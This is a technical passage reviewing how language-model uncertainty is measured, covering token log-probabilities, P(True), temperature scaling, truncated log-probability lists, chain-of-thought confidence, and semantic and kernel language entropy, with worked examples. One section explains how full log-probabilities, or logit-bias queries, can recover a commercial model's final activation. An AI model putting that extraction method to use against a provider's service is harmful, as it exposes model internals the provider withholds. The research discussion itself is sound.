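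The sequence log-probability, the simplest score, was among the best on average in Agnimo and colleagues' comparison of 46 estimators. Two of the other strong estimators are more complex. One uses a separate language-inference model to check whether alternative tokens would change the meaning of a claim, and the other uses disagreement among samples as a multiplier. Both ranked answers much as the sequence log-probability did, with correlations of at least 0.78. None of them was reliable in every setting. On answers that had to stick to a supplied document, the sequence log-probability scored between 0.64 and 0.75 for Mistral-7B when Agnimo and colleagues compared answers of similar length, and near or below chance for two Llama-2 models.

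P(True) has performed worse in tests than its fame would suggest. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy predicted errors better than P(True) on TriviaQA with OPT, an open model of 30 billion parameters. In one of their 2026 tests, Ou and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.65 for P(True), behind average token entropy at 0.69 and semantic entropy at 0.70, but ahead of stated confidence at 0.58. In another, P(True) scored 0.37, well below chance, and stated confidence did best with only 0.55. Agnimo and colleagues found that P(True) carried some information about Llama-2-13B's faithfulness to documents, at 0.63, but none about the faithfulness of the two smaller models. P(True) depends on a model's separate skill at judging answers, so it may work better on stronger models than on the old, small ones Agnimo and colleagues tested.

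### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the standard fix for a score that ranks answers well but is badly calibrated. The experimenter divides the logits by a single number T before applying softmax, choosing the T that makes the resulting probabilities best fit a set of questions with known answers, and then uses the same T on new questions. This doesn't change the model's sampling, because the experimenter rescales the scores afterwards.

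Suppose a model judges its own answers with a logit margin of 4 in favour of "True", which corresponds to 98 per cent, but only 73 per cent of those answers are right. Dividing by 4 brings the probability into line:

| Logit margin | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

Changing T doesn't change the order of the rows. For a two-way score, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−m/T)), which rises with m for every positive T, so the AUROC stays the same. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) gives an empirical example. Four confidence scores built from the same log-probabilities covered different ranges, but each was an increasing function of the others, so all four had exactly the same rank correlation with correctness, a weak 0.166.

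With more than two options, the guarantee fails. Suppose the chosen answer leads by 2 logits on a two-option question, and leads each of its three rivals by 4 logits on a four-option question. At T = 1 the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.95, so the four-option answer ranks higher. At T = 2 they are 0.73 and 0.71, and the order reverses, because raising the temperature adds more to the combined probability of the three weak rivals than to that of the single stronger one. Temperature scaling can therefore shift the AUROC of a multiple-choice score a little, in either direction.

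### What a short list leaves out

Commercial interfaces that return log-probabilities usually give them only for the most likely tokens, often up to 20. Suppose the 20 listed tokens hold 0.93 of the probability at some step, the twentieth has 0.002, and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The other 99,980 tokens then share 0.07. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) explains that the list determines this remainder exactly if its probabilities are properly normalised. No unlisted token can have a probability above 0.002, because it would then have made the list.

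These two facts put limits on the entropy of the unseen tail. It is lowest when the tail occupies as few tokens as possible, which here means 35 tokens with 0.002 each:

−0.07 × log 0.002 ≈ 0.44 nats

It is highest when all 99,980 tokens have equal shares:

−0.07 × log(0.07 / 99,980) ≈ 0.99 nats

So the tail adds between 0.44 and 0.99 nats to the listed tokens' contribution. The gap between these limits, about 0.56, is two thirds of the total entropy in the example of the three Australian cities. A common shortcut treats the tail as one token, which gives −0.07 × log 0.07, or 0.19. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025) proves that this shortcut never overstates the true entropy, but here it falls well below the lower limit of 0.44.

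The missing detail matters more if the experimenter wants to know how the model would behave at another temperature. At a temperature of 2, the 35-token tail would hold less than half of the probability, while the evenly spread tail would hold more than 95 per cent. An experimenter with full logits can calculate the new distribution directly.

For ranking answers, though, the tail seldom matters. Moslonka and colleagues examined 180,000 tokens from Mistral-Small-24B and found that the median probability outside the top ten was under 0.0001. Even spread evenly over the model's vocabulary, that would add only about 0.002 nats to the entropy. On TriviaQA, their error detector stopped improving once it had the top eight to ten log-probabilities. A 20-token list is therefore adequate for most claims about error. It is least informative at the steps where the model spreads its probability most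 widely, and claims about distribution often concern those steps.

Full logits also carry information that has nothing to do with the answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models pictures of coloured shapes and asked whether a given object was present. They then trained linear probes to recover facts about the picture from the logits of the first answer token. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe given only the "yes" and "no" logits identified the object's colour 14 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for guessing. A probe given the logits of a fixed set of a few dozen tokens reached 84 per cent, close to the 85 per cent from the best hidden layer. With only the 20 highest logits for each question, as through a commercial interface, accuracy was at most 48 per cent. The experiment didn't test uncertainty, but it shows how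 much information can be lost when only the highest logits are available.

### From logits to the final activation

That overlap between logits and hidden layers has a simple explanation. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the last step of a model as

zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

where h is the final activation, wᵢ is the row of the output matrix for token i, and bᵢ is a constant, which many models omit. Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in h. If h has 4,096 entries and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the full logits supply 100,000 equations for 4,096 unknowns. Anyone who has the output matrix can generally solve them and recover h.

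Log-probabilities work nearly as well. They lack the overall level of the logits, but that constant cancels when the experimenter subtracts one token's log-probability from another's:

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h + bᵢ − bⱼ

In this example, 4,097 log-probabilities give 4,096 such differences, enough to determine h as long as none of the equations is redundant. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result for models without the constants. Redundancy was a problem in their experiments because some tokens have nearly dependent rows, so they added 100 randomly chosen tokens to be safe. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimate that log-probabilities are needed for about 4,600 of the 100,277 tokens in the vocabulary.

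A list of 20 log-probabilities gives only 19 independent differences. The total probability of the tail and the cap on each unseen token's probability narrow the possibilities further, but they leave thousands of dimensions of h undetermined, so many different activations would produce the same list.

Someone outside the company that owns a model won't have its output matrix, so full log-probabilities reveal the final activation h only up to an unknown linear transformation, as though the space had been rotated and stretched. In principle, this makes no difference to a linear probe, because a probe is a weighted sum and training can find weights that undo the transformation. Full logits are therefore a form of last-layer access. A claim that a linear probe on the final activation finds something "beyond the logits" can only mean beyond a particular summary of them, such as entropy or a margin.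 This doesn't apply to probes on earlier layers, because the final activation does not generally determine earlier activations.

Users can sometimes extend a short list of log-probabilities. Some interfaces let them add a bias to a chosen token's logit, and Nazir and colleagues describe raising that bias until the token just becomes the model's top choice. The bias needed equals the gap between the token's original logit and the top token's, which gives the token's log-probability after a modest number of queries. Repeating this for a few thousand tokens would recover the final activation, provided the service still offers both logit bias and log-probabilities. Several providers have withdrawn log-probabilities.

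### Paraphrases, length and later training

Kuhn and colleagues object that token probabilities measure uncertainty about wording as well as about facts. They imagine a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" 50 per cent of the time, "It's Paris" 40 per cent and "London" 10 per cent. The predictive entropy is 0.94 nats, the same as if the second answer had been "Rome". The objection is correct for free text, and the usual reply is to group answers by meaning before computing the entropy. The objection does not apply when the prompt restricts the model to single-token options. If an experimenter can list the likely phrasings in advance, they can add the probabilities of those with the same meaning. In Dixon's example, one prompt gives "urgent review" 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, while a reworded prompt gives 0.20 and 0.40. The probability of an urgent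 response is 0.60 for both prompts.

Length also distorts an answer's probability. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a 20-token answer 0.12, so the longer answer looks less certain even though its tokens are equally probable. Normalising by length gives both answers a score of 0.9. Kuhn and colleagues note that this has little theoretical justification and amounts to assuming that uncertainty doesn't depend on length. The assumption fails on trivia questions with short answers, where a long reply may itself be a sign of uncertainty. Normalising can also hide a low probability on the one token that matters. In a ten-token sentence where the name of the city has a probability of 0.3 and every other token 0.99, the normalised score is still 0.88. Using the minimum token probability instead would reveal the uncertainty about the city, but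 it would also flag uncertainty over a harmless choice of words.

A deeper objection is that training after pretraining can leave a model with probabilities that need not reflect how often it is right. In pretraining, a model does best by matching the frequencies in its data. If Canberra is the right continuation 70 per cent of the time and Sydney the other 30, a model that gives Canberra probability q has an average loss of −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7. Developers then train the model further, often by rewarding good answers. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which keeps rising until q = 1. This pushes the model to put all its probability on its best guess. Developers usually penalise large departures from the pretrained model, which limits the effect but doesn't remove it.

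Defenders can reply that this is a failure of calibration, which temperature scaling can often repair. That works only if the trained model still gives higher probabilities to the answers it is more likely to get right. If training pushes the probability of every answer it gives close to 1, there may be little difference left to rescale. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) reports something close to this in models with up to about a billion parameters. In 32 of 35 combinations of question set and model pair, average token entropy was below 0.01 bits for both right and wrong answers.

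The result is hard to trust, however. In one example, the model's token entropy was zero to three decimal places, yet five samples gave the answers D, A, B, D and C. If D had a probability of 0.999, three or more of five samples would be something other than D only about once in 100 million tries. The entropy and the samples must have come from different distributions, perhaps because the prompts or the text before the answer differed. With only 20 to 50 questions in each test, the study is weak evidence that small models' token probabilities are useless.

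### Answers that follow a chain of thought

When a model writes a chain of thought before answering, the chain largely determines the answer, so the model can give the answer tokens probabilities near 1 even when the answer is wrong. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested this on models that answer questions about images. It measured how well confidence ranked the answers by discarding the least confident first and comparing the fall in errors with the fall under a perfect ranking. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means one no better than random. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems. The last column is for a version of the model trained to reason.

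| | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64% | 70% | 80% |
| Ranking by answer probability | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Ranking by a form of P(True) | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Ranking by agreement among ten chains | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

As the model got better at the problems, the probability of its answer stopped indicating which solutions were right. To find out why, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 reasoning chains on another set of questions, replaced every mention of the final answer with a blank marker, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 the model achieved without reasoning. Blanking out an equal number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21, so the answer's probability had mostly measured agreement with the chain.

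The ranking score for agreement among chains fell from 0.53 to 0.26 when the task was to identify breeds of cats and dogs, where reasoning slightly lowered accuracy. Agreement still scored higher than the answer's probability, but lower than P(True).

Some methods use token probabilities to discard reasoning chains whose tokens have low confidence. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) finds that, in the chains it examined, such filters work in large part by favoring shorter chains, which are more often correct. Anyone proposing a confidence score for reasoning should first check that it predicts correctness better than a token count.

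For a claim about how a reasoning model's answers are distributed, the right quantity is the probability of an answer a averaged over chains r:

p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) p(a | x, r) ≈ (1/K) Σₖ p(a | x, rₖ)

The order of averaging and computing entropy matters. Suppose again that half the chains lead to Canberra and half to Sydney, each with a final probability of 0.99, and that the other city gets the remaining 0.01. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.5 for each city and an entropy of 0.69 nats. Computing the entropy within each chain and then averaging gives 0.06, because the disagreement appears only between chains. Welch and colleagues tested a measure with the same flaw, which averaged the log-probabilities of ten answers, each conditioned on its own chain. With the model trained to reason, it scored 0.04 on MathVista, against 0.77 for agreement, though it beat agreement on one of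 the other three question sets.

Correct averaging removes most of the advantage of logits. If every chain ends in near certainty, adding up the probabilities is almost the same as counting votes, which requires only the text. With ten chains and two equally likely answers, either method has a standard error of about 0.16.

An experimenter can instead read the probabilities before the model has committed to an answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* stops some models' reasoning 95 per cent of the way through, supplies the opening words of an answer, and applies temperature scaling to the log-probabilities of the options at that point. The timing affects what the number means. *CALIBER* explains, for stated confidence, that an estimate made before reasoning concerns whether the model is likely to solve the problem, while one made afterwards concerns whether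 this particular solution is right. A model that solves a problem in half of its attempts could correctly report 50 per cent before it starts and 95 per cent after reasoning that went well.

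## Measuring uncertainty over meanings: how semantic entropy is computed

Semantic entropy is a response to the objection that token probabilities measure uncertainty about wording as well as facts. It groups answers that mean the same thing before computing the entropy. Kuhn and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) revised it and tested it on more models and kinds of question.

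Semantic entropy was designed to catch confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so the model may give a different one when asked again. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model might correctly name the protein variant KRAS G12C on one run and wrongly name G12D on the next, given the same prompt.

### From ten answers to one number

The 2024 procedure has five steps:

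1. Ask the model to answer a question in one brief but complete sentence, and draw ten answers at a temperature of 1.
2. Draw one more answer at a temperature of 0.1, and grade it as right or wrong.
3. Sort the ten answers into groups with the same meaning.
4. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1.
5. Compute the entropy of the rescaled totals.

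The first step restricts sampling with top-p set to 0.9, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 90 per cent of the probability, and top-k set to 50, which keeps at most 50 tokens. The low-temperature answer represents the model's best attempt and is not used to calculate the entropy. The AUROC therefore measures how well the entropy of the ten sampled answers predicts whether this eleventh answer is right.

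In Kuhn and colleagues' example of the French capital, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" had probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the entropy without grouping was 0.94 nats. Grouping the first two gives Paris 0.9 and London 0.1, and the entropy falls to

−(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.33 nats

### Sorting answers by meaning

The method treats two answers as equivalent if each entails the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other. "On 1 October 1998" and "in 1998" aren't equivalent, because the first entails the second but the second doesn't specify the day. The check must also include the question, because "Paris" is a claim only when it answers a question such as "What is the capital of France?"

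A natural language inference model, or a general chatbot with a suitable prompt, makes each judgement. The grouping works as follows:

1. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
2. Compare the next answer with the first member of an existing group, checking entailment in both directions.
3. If both directions hold, add the answer to that group and move on to the next answer.
4. If not, try the next group. If no group matches, start a new one.
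5. Repeat until every answer has a group.

If the five answers are "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "Sydney", "The capital is Canberra" and "Sydney, I believe", the second answer matches the first and joins its group. The third doesn't match "Canberra", so it starts a new group. The fourth matches "Canberra", so it isn't compared with "Sydney". The fifth doesn't match "Canberra" but does match "Sydney". This takes five comparisons, or ten entailment checks, and produces groups of three and two.

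With ten answers, the number of comparisons ranges from 9, if all the answers agree, to 45, if they all differ. These comparisons take little computation when the checker is small. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and found each comparison quicker than generating a single token from the large model under test. Generating the extra answers takes more computation. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the blog post accompanying the 2024 paper, OATML (the Oxford research group behind both papers) puts the total at roughly ten times the computation of a plain answer. Researchers have also trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a model's activations, which avoids generating the extra answers.

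The checker makes mistakes. When Kuhn and colleagues hand-labelled 300 cases from each of two question sets, DeBERTa was right on 93 per cent of the TriviaQA cases and about 95 per cent of the CoQA cases. At a temperature of 1.5, however, many of the sampled answers were nonsensical, and its accuracy fell to 61 per cent. OATML describes another error, in which the checker treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer when the question was which organ encephalitis inflames, although only "brain" is correct.

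Such errors can also make the result depend on the order of the answers. Suppose the checker accepts A and B as equivalent, and B and C, but not A and C. If B comes first, A and C both join its group, and the entropy is zero. If A comes first, B joins its group, but C doesn't match A and starts a new one. The entropy is then 0.64 if the three answers are weighted equally. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge the problem but report that it caused no noticeable trouble in practice.

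### Three ways to estimate the entropy

Nobody can list every answer a model might give, so the entropy has to come from the sample. Three formulas are in use, and they can give very different numbers for the same answers. Let pᵢ be the summed probability of the sampled answers in group i, and let G be the number of groups. The formula printed in the 2023 paper averages the log-probabilities of the groups:

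−(1/G) Σᵢ log pᵢ

The 2024 formula first rescales the group probabilities and then weights each group by its share:

−Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ, where qᵢ = pᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼ

The discrete formula has the same form but ignores token probabilities. It sets qᵢ to the share of samples in the group:

qᵢ = nᵢ / M

where nᵢ is the number of answers in group i and M is the total number of answers.

For the Paris and London example, the 2023 formula gives −(log 0.9 + log 0.1) / 2, or about 1.20. That can't be right, because the entropy of two meanings is at most log 2, or about 0.69. The table compares the formula with the true entropy, assuming the sample includes every meaning.

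| Probabilities of the meanings | True entropy | 2023 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.34 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 | 1.20 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.06 | 2.31 |

The formula is correct when the model is evenly split between two meanings, but it makes the model look more uncertain as the split becomes more lopsided.

The error comes from averaging over distinct groups instead of samples. An average over samples would be correct, because each meaning appears among the samples in proportion to its probability. With nine Paris answers and one London, the average of −log p is (9 × 0.105 + 2.303) / 10 = 0.33, which matches the entropy. More generally, the expected value of −log p for a random sample is −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, the definition of entropy, so the average is unbiased as long as the probabilities are known. An average over distinct groups counts Paris and London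 once each, so London gets half the weight even though the model gives that answer only a tenth of the time.

Kuhn and colleagues called their estimator unbiased. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues examined the code and found that it did average over groups (*Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, 2024). OATML says that the old and new estimators should have the same expected value and that it switched because the new one worked much better. The expected values are the same only if the old estimator averages over samples.

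The mistake affected results less in practice than the table suggests. A meaning with a probability of 0.01 rarely appears among ten samples, and when only one group appears, the old formula usually gives a confident model a low score. Aichberger and colleagues compared the old estimator with a corrected one on several sizes of OPT. On the 30-billion-parameter model, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.817 to 0.831 on TriviaQA and from 0.745 to 0.767 on CoQA.

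On TruthfulQA, the AUROC rose from 0.438 to 0.864. The second figure is surprisingly high for questions about misconceptions, on which models tend to repeat the same mistake. One reason may be that the grading accepts "I have no comment" as a correct answer to some questions, so a model that keeps repeating this phrase gives consistent answers that are graded as correct.

The discrete formula is the easiest to compute by hand. If six of ten answers mean Canberra, three Sydney and one Melbourne, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats. This formula requires only repeated samples from the same prompt, not logits or log-probabilities. The 2024 formula requires the log-probability of each token in the sampled answers, but not scores for the rest of the vocabulary.

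Token probabilities help most when there are few samples. Suppose three samples are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London". The discrete formula uses only the two-to-one split between meanings and gives 0.64. The 2024 formula uses the samples' probabilities, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and gives the exact value, 0.33.

Farquhar and colleagues normalise each answer's probability for length, which can distort the result. For example, a one-token answer might have a probability of 0.9 and a ten-token rival a probability of 0.1. The rival's length-normalised probability is 0.1 to the power of one tenth, or 0.79. If each distinct answer counts once, the shares become 0.53 and 0.47, and the entropy is 0.69 instead of the 0.33 it would be without normalisation. The discrete formula avoids this problem because it counts how often each meaning appears. In their tests, the two versions performed about equally well.

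### The 2024 results

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six chat models that were current in 2023: three sizes of Llama 2, two of Falcon, and Mistral 7B. They used five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google searches and arithmetic word problems, which made 30 combinations of model and task. The researchers removed the answer-containing passages that normally come with some of the questions, because with them the models made too few mistakes to study. GPT-4 graded the answers against reference answers.

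| Method | Graded examples it uses | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | None | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Up to 20, in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | None | 0.691 |
| Regression on the final activation | 400 per question set | 0.687 |

Naive entropy is computed from length-normalised answer probabilities without grouping the answers by meaning. The regression is a simple probe that predicts from the model's final activation whether the answer will be correct. The probe did even worse when Farquhar and colleagues trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another, whereas semantic entropy needs no training. Semantic entropy also performed consistently across model families and sizes, with averages between 0.78 and 0.81.

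Two examples show where semantic entropy's advantage over naive entropy came from. When asked which sector of construction includes refineries and mills, Llama 2 70B gave the same answer in several different wordings. Naive entropy flagged this as a confabulation, but semantic entropy did not. When asked what the protein STARD10 does, the model gave a different function each time, and both methods flagged it.

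Grouping answers by meaning explains only part of semantic entropy's performance. In the 2023 tests with OPT-30B, counting the distinct meanings among ten answers had an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. The model's answers had an average of 1.9 distinct meanings on questions it got right and 3.9 on those it got wrong. On CoQA the averages were closer, at 1.3 and 1.8, and counting did much worse than semantic entropy, with an AUROC of 0.66 against 0.77.

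The semantic entropy results support claims about distribution and error. In the terms used here, Farquhar and colleagues go beyond this evidence when they suggest it shows that models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than earlier work had found. An observer computes semantic entropy by comparing ten separate runs, and none of those runs needs to contain an internal estimate of how much the answers vary.

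### Checking the claims in a biography

Whole paragraphs are hard to group by meaning because each makes many claims, and two paragraphs may agree on some and conflict on others. Resampling one sentence at a time doesn't help much either, because in a biography, for example, the new sentence may be about the person's family when the old one was about their career.

Farquhar and colleagues instead broke each paragraph into separate claims and turned each claim into questions. They tested this on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who were notable enough for a Wikipedia page but not widely covered online. A language model extracted 150 factual claims, and the researchers marked 45 of them as false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions to which the claim might be the answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The researchers computed the discrete semantic entropy of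 those three answers plus the original claim, then averaged it over the six questions. Because GPT-4 sometimes declined to answer, they set the entropy to its maximum when more than half of the answers contained words such as "unknown" or "unclear".

Farquhar and colleagues used the discrete version because GPT-4 did not expose token probabilities at the time. It had a higher AUROC than both asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true and using a sampled form of P(True), although P(True) did slightly better once they had discarded the most doubtful 20 per cent of claims. The test is small, and claims about the same person aren't independent, so it shows that the approach can work but gives little evidence of how well it would work elsewhere. The approach also takes a lot of computation, because it needs 18 extra answers for each claim. They identify the question-writing step as the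 main source of errors, since some questions didn't address the point of the claim.

### Errors that never vary

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a semantic entropy of zero. OATML says the method won't catch false facts or faulty reasoning learned in training, or deliberate deception. Mudgal reports that Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, had near-zero semantic entropy on all five question sets even though it got 35 to 60 per cent of the questions wrong. The tests were too small to give exact error rates, but errors that common should have clearly raised the entropy if the wrong answers had varied.

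Farquhar and colleagues reply that confabulations make up a large share of errors. They add that semantic entropy outperformed the regression on activations, even though the regression could in principle detect consistent errors too. This is weak evidence, because the regression may have done worse only because it was a poor probe trained on a few hundred examples.

The AUROC itself provides a better argument. Let f be the share of wrong answers with zero semantic entropy. No right answer can have a lower entropy than zero, so each of these wrong answers can at best tie with a right one, and a tie counts half. Even if every other comparison comes out correctly, then,

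AUROC ≤ 1 − f/2

An average AUROC of 0.790 means that f was at most 0.42 on average, so at least 58 per cent of the wrong answers came from questions on which the checker judged that the model's sampled answers varied in meaning. That fits the claim that confabulation was common in the models of 2023, though some of the variation may have come from grouping mistakes. Applying the bound to later models would require measuring their AUROC. In the tests where Hayes and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.48 on difficult questions, every wrong answer could have been consistent under this bound.

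### Where one meaning ends and another begins

Strict two-way entailment can split answers over details that don't matter. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some sampled answers gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The checker put them in separate groups, so the model looked uncertain about the date even though its answers agreed. With one answer giving the year and two giving the full date, the discrete semantic entropy is 0.64.

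A looser rule, which Farquhar and colleagues used for the biographies, would fix this case. It merges two answers if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other, so the year and the full date would share a group. But it can also merge conflicting answers, because the algorithm compares each new answer only with the first member of the group. If "in 1998" comes first, "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998" can both join it, and the entropy would be zero. No fixed rule for merging answers can determine in advance whether a detail matters, because that depends on the question.

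Kernel language entropy, which Nikitin and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids the choice by allowing answers to be partly similar. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, describe how it works. Each sampled answer becomes a point in a graph. The link between two answers has a weight of 2 if each entails the other, 1 if only one direction holds, and 0 if neither does. From this graph the method derives a kernel K, which is a matrix of similarities between answers, scaled so that its diagonal entries sum to 1. The uncertainty is the von Neumann entropy of the kernel:

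−Σₖ λₖ log λₖ

where the λₖ are the eigenvalues of K. Roughly speaking, each eigenvalue gives the weight of one independent direction in which the answers differ. If all the answers are equivalent, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the entropy is zero.

A simplified kernel shows the effect on the BSkyB answers. Give equivalent answers a similarity of 1, answers with one-way entailment 0.5 and unrelated answers 0, and divide everything by the number of answers. For the year followed by two copies of the full date, this gives

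| | 1998 | 1 October 1998 | 1 October 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1998** | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| **1 October 1998** | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| **1 October 1998** | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The eigenvalues are 0.79, 0.21 and 0, so the entropy is 0.52. This is between the 0.64 we get by splitting the answers into two groups and the 0 we get by merging them into one. Replacing each 0.17 with 0 changes the eigenvalues to 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The nonzero eigenvalues are then the two groups' shares of the answers, so the entropy equals ordinary discrete semantic entropy.

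Kernel language entropy needs only text, and it uses the same samples and entailment checks as semantic entropy. But it has to compare every pair of answers, and its accuracy still depends on the checker. If the checker wrongly marks "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent, the kernel will also treat them as equivalent.

### Alternatives that ten samples miss

If a model's answers have one meaning with probability 0.95 and another with probability 0.05, the second is absent from ten samples about 60 per cent of the time, since 0.95¹⁰ is 0.60. The discrete estimate is then zero, although the true entropy is 0.20. When the second meaning does appear, the estimate is usually 0.33 or more. Over many repetitions the estimates average 0.15, about a quarter below the true value.

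Top-p sampling can remove an alternative completely. Suppose the limit is 0.9 and the first token is "Paris" with probability 0.95 and "London" with 0.05. "Paris" alone exceeds the limit, so the filter removes "London" and no sample will start with it. Farquhar and colleagues did not find their results particularly sensitive to the details of sampling, but they were using semantic entropy to predict errors. Using it to describe a model's full distribution requires turning such filters off.

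Drawing more than ten samples did not significantly improve error prediction in Kuhn and colleagues' tests on CoQA, which used up to 20. Raising the temperature makes answers more varied but less accurate. Kuhn and colleagues found that 0.5 worked best for predicting errors, whereas the 2024 paper used 1.0.

Aichberger and colleagues deliberately search for alternative answers that differ in meaning. They start from one answer and score each possible token swap by how much the original token contributes to the meaning, how far the new token would change it, and how probable the new token is. They make the highest-ranked swap, discard everything after it, and let the model finish the sentence. They then weight the new answer by the probability of the replacement token, so that unlikely alternatives count less than likely ones. The method requires token probabilities and a way to make the model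 continue from a chosen opening.

In one of their examples, the question is when the Declaration of Independence was signed. Five ordinary samples all gave 4 July 1776, which counts as wrong in the question set. The first token swap produced 2 August, when most of the delegates signed. But forcing a token doesn't always produce a different answer. Aichberger and colleagues imagine replacing "Einstein" with "Schweitzer" in an answer about who proposed relativity. A confident model might complete the sentence by stating that Albert Schweitzer didn't propose it, but Albert Einstein did.

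With ten answers per question on CoQA, the search found 74 per cent more meanings than ordinary sampling, but for OPT-30B the AUROC rose only from 0.767 to 0.768. It rose from 0.831 to 0.840 on TriviaQA and by more on TruthfulQA, from 0.864 to 0.927. So on ordinary questions, finding the meanings that ten samples miss does little to help predict whether an answer is right. Those meanings matter more for claims about the distribution of answers, such as that a model never gives a particular answer.

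### Questions with several good answers

Tomov and colleagues' proof implies that semantic entropy can't distinguish a model that knows several correct answers from one that is guessing. Farquhar and colleagues say they don't try to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, yet they attribute the errors that semantic entropy detects to a lack of knowledge. That interpretation is reasonable when each question has one right answer, as in most of their tests, but not in general.

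Aichberger and colleagues go further and derive semantic entropy as the aleatoric part of uncertainty. They start from a cross-entropy decomposition like Tomov and colleagues', but they average over the models that the training data might have produced:

E[CE(p, p̃)] = H(p) + E[KL(p ‖ p̃)]

Here p is the given model's distribution over meanings, p̃ is another plausible model's, and E averages over such models. H(p) is the semantic entropy. The last term, the epistemic part, measures how much the plausible models differ from the given one. No amount of sampling from a single model can reveal it.

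The word "aleatoric" can mislead here because it refers to the entropy of the model's own distribution of answers, whereas Tomov and colleagues use it for the entropy of the true distribution. The two distributions match only if the model has learned the true one correctly. A model that splits its answers between G12C and G12D when asked for sotorasib's target has high "aleatoric" uncertainty by the definition used here, even though the drug has only one target.

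Human-graded results on ambiguous questions are consistent with the problem but don't establish how large it is. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, semantic entropy for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.76 on 100 TriviaQA questions and 0.68 on 100 ambiguous ones. With so few questions, the gap could be due to chance, and the two sets differ in other ways. The most direct response is to add an estimate of ambiguity to the error predictor, as Staliūnaitė and colleagues did, but their estimates were unreliable.

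### Semantic entropy on newer models

On ordinary factual questions, semantic entropy predicts errors in newer models about as well as it did in 2024. Wang and Zhang report an average of 0.76 on open-ended questions for models including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, close to the original 0.790. But other methods, some of which need much less computation, now often match or beat it.

Seifi and colleagues compared methods on twelve open models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, that answer questions about images. They found that the best method depended on the length of the answer. The table shows average AUROC and the compute used relative to a plain answer.

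| Method | Cost | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy | 2× | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| P(True) | 2× | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | 11× | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy | 11× | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Grouping answers by meaning adds little when the answers are short. On multiple-choice questions, ten samples fell into only 1.4 to 2.3 groups on average, and many questions had just one group. Token entropy can still detect when the model gives some probability to another option in such cases, so it matched semantic entropy with about a fifth of the compute. Seifi and colleagues computed token entropy at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, the temperature they used to generate the answers, its AUROC on short answers was only 0.62.

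In long answers, one uncertain token is weak evidence about the whole answer, and the methods that compare meanings did much better than token entropy. Kernel language entropy beat semantic entropy at every length, which suggests that partial similarity in meaning is informative. However, among models with at least 26 billion parameters, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.76 on long answers, compared with 0.72 for kernel language entropy. Farquhar and colleagues had noticed that P(True) improved with model size and suggested it might become more competitive on very capable models.

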